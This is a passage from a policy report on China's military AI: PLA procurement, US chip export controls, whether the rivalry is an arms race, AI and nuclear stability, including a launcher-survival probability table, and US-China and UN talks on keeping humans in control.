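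The PLA publishes thousands of requests and pays for the results, which it would have little reason to do if it could simply take what it needed. Many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies. McFaul and colleagues say that state firms are also still shielded from competition, especially in major weapons. The researchers can't tell whether fusion policy brought in the new vendors, because China's technology industry grew enormously over the same years and some of these companies might have sold to the PLA anyway.

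Corruption is another obstacle. In March 2026, Xi told PLA delegates to watch where money flows, how officials use power and whether quality control works. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis (2026) reported that senior defence industry officials were expelled from the legislature around the same time. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*, corruption and poor governance in the PLA undermine its technological progress.

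On this evidence, fusion works better for software than for weapons. A small company can adapt a vision model for a PLA unit in six months, but it can't easily replace a state shipyard or missile maker. Open models widen this gap because they let the PLA benefit from civilian AI without involving the commission, signing a contract or getting the developer's consent.

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China partly to slow the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick argue that the restrictions help because they slow the commercial labs whose models the PLA uses, and because the PLA wants the chips for itself. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's export-controlled H100s, and McFaul and Bresnick have found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware since 2023.

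WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, found the same pattern in more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the PLA from getting the chips, and that some suppliers hid American chips inside "domestic" servers.

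Some PLA units kept asking for Nvidia products despite the security risk, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. A cautious army would probably agree with him, and many PLA procurement notices do require domestic technology. Outsiders don't know how many Nvidia products those units received.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. ByteDance and Alibaba train models this way, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting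 GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. The law firm considers some of the government's claims about past arrangements legally contestable.

That threshold is far above the 16 chips the PLA laboratory wanted. The rule would affect the PLA mainly by slowing the next generation of Chinese commercial models. PLA units could keep using the models they have already downloaded, and an older model may be good enough for translation or sorting sonar data.

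Controls on research are harder to target than controls on chips, which few companies can make. McFaul and colleagues are much more cautious about research controls. They find that most of the vendors and research institutions in their data are not under US sanctions, but warn that blanket limits on work with Chinese universities could disrupt useful research and damage American science. A ban broad enough to cover East China Normal University for its five contracts would also affect many academics who have never worked for the PLA.

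## Does intelligentization feed an arms race or make nuclear war more likely?

China and the United States each treat the other's military AI as a reason to build more of their own. This security dilemma can be dangerous even if spending never reaches the level of an arms race. AI could make nuclear war more likely by leading one side to believe that it can destroy the other's nuclear forces, or by rushing leaders into acting on a false alarm. There is no public evidence that it has done either yet. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither government appears to have published a text or a way to check compliance.

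### Is it an arms race?

In an arms race, rivals build up their forces unusually fast, each because the other is doing so. A security dilemma, which can arise without an arms race, begins when a state does something for its own defence that another state sees as a threat. If the second state responds in kind, both may end up less safe. For example, China may want software that tracks American submarines because it fears a surprise attack, but the US Navy sees only that its submarines are becoming easier to find.

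Edward Geist, an American nuclear historian, wrote in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (2016) that the race had begun and that governments should try to manage it. In *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), Elsa Kania objected to the term "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI did not meet the usual scholarly test of an arms race, abnormally fast growth in military spending, since it took up less than 1% of the American defence budget. He still considered the competition dangerous, because armies that believe they are in a race may do too little safety testing.

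Scharre's argument still holds for China on the public figures. The PLA's published AI contracts come to roughly 0.1% of military spending, and the announced defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The American figure is more out of date. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems alone for fiscal year 2026, more than 1% of a budget of about $1 trillion.

Spending is also an unusually poor measure of this technology. Commercial labs pay for most AI development, and a PLA unit can download an open model for free. Accountants may also record the cost of a new drone's AI as part of the cost of the drone. The two militaries could therefore be racing without their budgets showing it, although that makes the claim of a race hard to disprove.

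There is better evidence that China and the United States react to each other. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that PLA strategists had closely studied the Third Offset, an American programme to keep a military lead partly through AI and autonomy. In its 2019 defence white paper, China also accused the United States of using technological innovation to pursue absolute military superiority.

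China's arms control white paper of November 2025, posted by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same sentence says that China is developing its military AI in line with "global military revolution trends", its security needs and the state of its own forces. Following global trends is hard to distinguish from trying to keep up with the United States.

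At a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, the Chinese delegate Li Chijiang again said that China would advance military intelligentization without joining a race. He called on all countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, wrote more bluntly that Washington avoids binding rules to protect its head start, while China is catching up and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems. Jin added that each side worries the other would break any commitment, and called this a prisoner's dilemma. Jin's account clearly explains how mistrust keeps both sides building, but Jin is a newspaper reporter and doesn't speak for the CMC.

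Some American officials reason similarly. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each government describes its own AI as a defence against the other's, as expected in a security dilemma. But the PLA has other reasons to want AI, including its lack of combat experience and the example of recent wars, so it would probably keep buying it even if the Americans stopped.

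### Hiding nuclear weapons from better sensors

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. It depends on each side having a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, which makes a surprise attack suicidal. If one side loses that capability, it may feel pressure to fire its weapons before they are destroyed, and the other may be tempted to attack while it can.

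China especially needs nuclear forces that can survive a first strike because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that Beijing repeated this policy in the 2025 white paper and said it keeps its forces at the "minimum level" its security requires. US intelligence alleges that China has meanwhile put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Satellites can easily find silos, while submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive mainly by hiding and moving.

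AI could make missile trucks and submarines harder to hide. Software can scan satellite images fast enough to find a truck before it drives away. It can also search sonar recordings for the faint sound of a submarine, and PLA units have asked suppliers for help with this.

But searching a whole country would produce many false alarms, as in the earlier example of a destroyer among merchant ships. The defender can also add decoys, use tunnels, move at night, and use AI to work out which roads the enemy's satellites are watching.

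Fear of such a search could do harm even if the search would fail, as Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in the RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). A government that wrongly believes its launchers are exposed may still build more of them, or send them out of their bases early in a crisis.

### An illustration: 12 launchers

Suppose a country has 12 mobile launchers with one missile each. An attacker finds each launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others, and destroys every launcher it finds. The expected number of survivors is 12 × (1 − *p*). The attacker finds all 12 with probability *p*¹², so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*¹². The numbers are invented and don't describe China's forces.

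| Chance of finding each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 99.98% |
| 80% | 2.4 | 93% |
| 90% | 1.2 | 72% |
| 95% | 0.6 | 46% |
| 99% | 0.12 | 11% |

Even if surveillance improved greatly, from 50% to 80%, the attacker would still face retaliation 93 times out of 100. At 90%, there would still be a 72% chance that at least one nuclear missile survives. Few leaders would take that risk in peacetime, but a leader who already expected a nuclear attack might take it in a crisis.

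The defender could respond by building more launchers. With 24 launchers and *p* at 90%, the chance that at least one survives rises from 72% to 92%. Better AI for finding launchers could therefore lead to a race in missile numbers, although there is no good evidence that this is why China built its new silos.

Missile defence makes the problem worse. If the attacker can also shoot down half of the surviving missiles, then at *p* = 90% each of the original 12 has only a 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through falls to 46%. This helps explain why the 2025 white paper criticizes Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and calls for an end to global missile defence systems.

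The calculation depends heavily on each launcher being found or missed independently of the others. Real launchers often share weaknesses, such as a common radio signal or a habit of parking under bridges. In an extreme case, the attacker's software might find all 12 launchers 90% of the time and none the other 10%. Each launcher would still have a 90% chance of being found, and the expected number of survivors would still be 1.2, but the chance that any survive would fall from 72% to 10%. The attacker, however, would now have a 10% chance of facing all 12, which was practically impossible before. It would badly want to know in advance whether its software would work.

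Dependence can also help the defender. If the attacker has only enough drones to follow ten launchers at a time, at least two will escape, however good its software is.

### False alarms and faster decisions

AI could also cause a nuclear war by making mistakes. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reviews the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of attacks and carry orders to nuclear forces. There is little real data to train such software on, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in an actual crisis. An enemy could corrupt the training data, and officers under pressure may trust a machine's answer because it seems objective.

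In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles because of sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. A modern system might make fewer such mistakes, but they might be more convincing. Petrov would have had more trouble dismissing a warning that combined the satellite report with other data and gave a confidence of 98%.

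Software can also detect a real event correctly but misidentify the motive. A country may move its launchers out of their bases because it fears an attack, and the other side's software may classify the movement as preparation to fire. If that side then raises its own alert level, the first country's software will detect and report the change.

Another danger arises when conventional and nuclear forces share command networks. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that an attack on satellites or radars used for conventional war could then look like the start of a nuclear strike. China's DF-26 missile can carry either type of warhead, so an attacker could hit nuclear missiles while trying to destroy conventional ones. System destruction warfare adds to the danger because it calls for attacking the enemy's networks first. An AI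 system that ranks targets by how much damage their loss would cause may well rank a shared relay first, and it won't account for the nuclear risk unless it is programmed to.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States have objected that such warnings leave out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, according to RSIS. The objection has merit, because better sensors could show that a suspected launch was only a fire, or that a rival's missiles were still in their bases. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents. If software cut the time needed to confirm a launch warning from ten minutes to two, leaders would have eight more minutes to think or call the other side. They would lose that benefit if their armed forces responded sooner instead, and much PLA writing on intelligentized war treats speed as the main attraction.

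The same information can reassure a defender or guide an attacker, so its effect on stability isn't fixed. A false alarm still seems a more immediate danger than a disarming strike, since it requires only faulty software and a frightened commander, and a successful strike would require almost perfect software.

### Xi's call for human control

On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should ensure AI is "always under human control" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026). He called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also asked how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, but did not mention armies or weapons. Thirteen days later, he told the Politburo to strengthen the military use of unmanned intelligent technology.

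The Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) argues that Beijing presents itself as a responsible AI power to reassure diplomats and developing countries, while its military programme conflicts with that image. PLA writers who expect humans to eventually leave the decision loop lend this reading some support.

Xi could want far more AI in the PLA and still want every machine to follow orders, since a party that insists on commanding the army has good reason to dislike weapons that act on their own. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy, notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati found Xi's mention of losing control of AI more novel because it was his first known reference to that specific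 risk.

The second reading fits Xi's words better, but it is harder to maintain in combat, when a drone that loses its data link has to either stop or carry on alone. Xi has not said publicly which it should do.

### What Xi agreed with Biden and Trump

In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. The agreement did not cover software that might warn of an attack or recommend a response, so a president could comply with it and still act on a software error.

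Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons. But Bessent's first description covers any military decision that uses AI, while his second covers only major actions. He also said that no major operation should be "launched" without a human being involved, which leaves open what machines may do after the launch. An officer who had only approved drones' rules in advance would arguably count as involved.

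The Chinese account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own proposal and doesn't mention military AI. It also reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", but "strategic stability" here seems to mean steady relations in general rather than a nuclear balance.

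Trump was cool towards regulation at the same meeting, warning that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Bessent, an American official who doesn't run the armed forces, may have described the conversation accurately, but for now his account is the only evidence for the military part.

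Compliance would be hard to check even with a signed agreement. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone's software waits for permission, and an update could remove that step. It would be easier for the two sides to start by agreeing on definitions and explaining their procedures to each other. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution already run an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and security, which UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, treats as an example of good confidence-building practice.

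### How China votes and what it signs

China has been less willing to accept such commitments at the United Nations. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against. China abstained, although Xi had accepted human control over nuclear use a year earlier. RSIS says China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. The resolution went further than the Biden-Xi agreement, since it covered whole command systems and urged nuclear states to publish their policies.

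China has also stopped endorsing the documents produced by the summits on responsible military AI. It endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023, but not the second, in Seoul in 2024. RSIS (2026) noted that the third, from A Coruña, was the first that neither China nor the United States signed. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing states, including France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons. Chinese officials say they prefer rules made through the UN, but that doesn't explain why China endorsed the Hague document.

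China's position on autonomous weapons is less strict than it sounds. The 2025 white paper calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" but doesn't specify which systems are relevant. In 2018, China told UN negotiators that it was worried about autonomous weapons that act without human control for their whole mission, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Almost no army would want a weapon that fits this very narrow description, and a drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside it.

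China wants to discuss AI weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. In a working paper, China (2025) called the treaty "the most appropriate forum" and supported further expert talks, but did not ask for a ban. The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 and failed to start treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the members settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. Because members decide by consensus, China can also block any limit that the PLA doesn't want.
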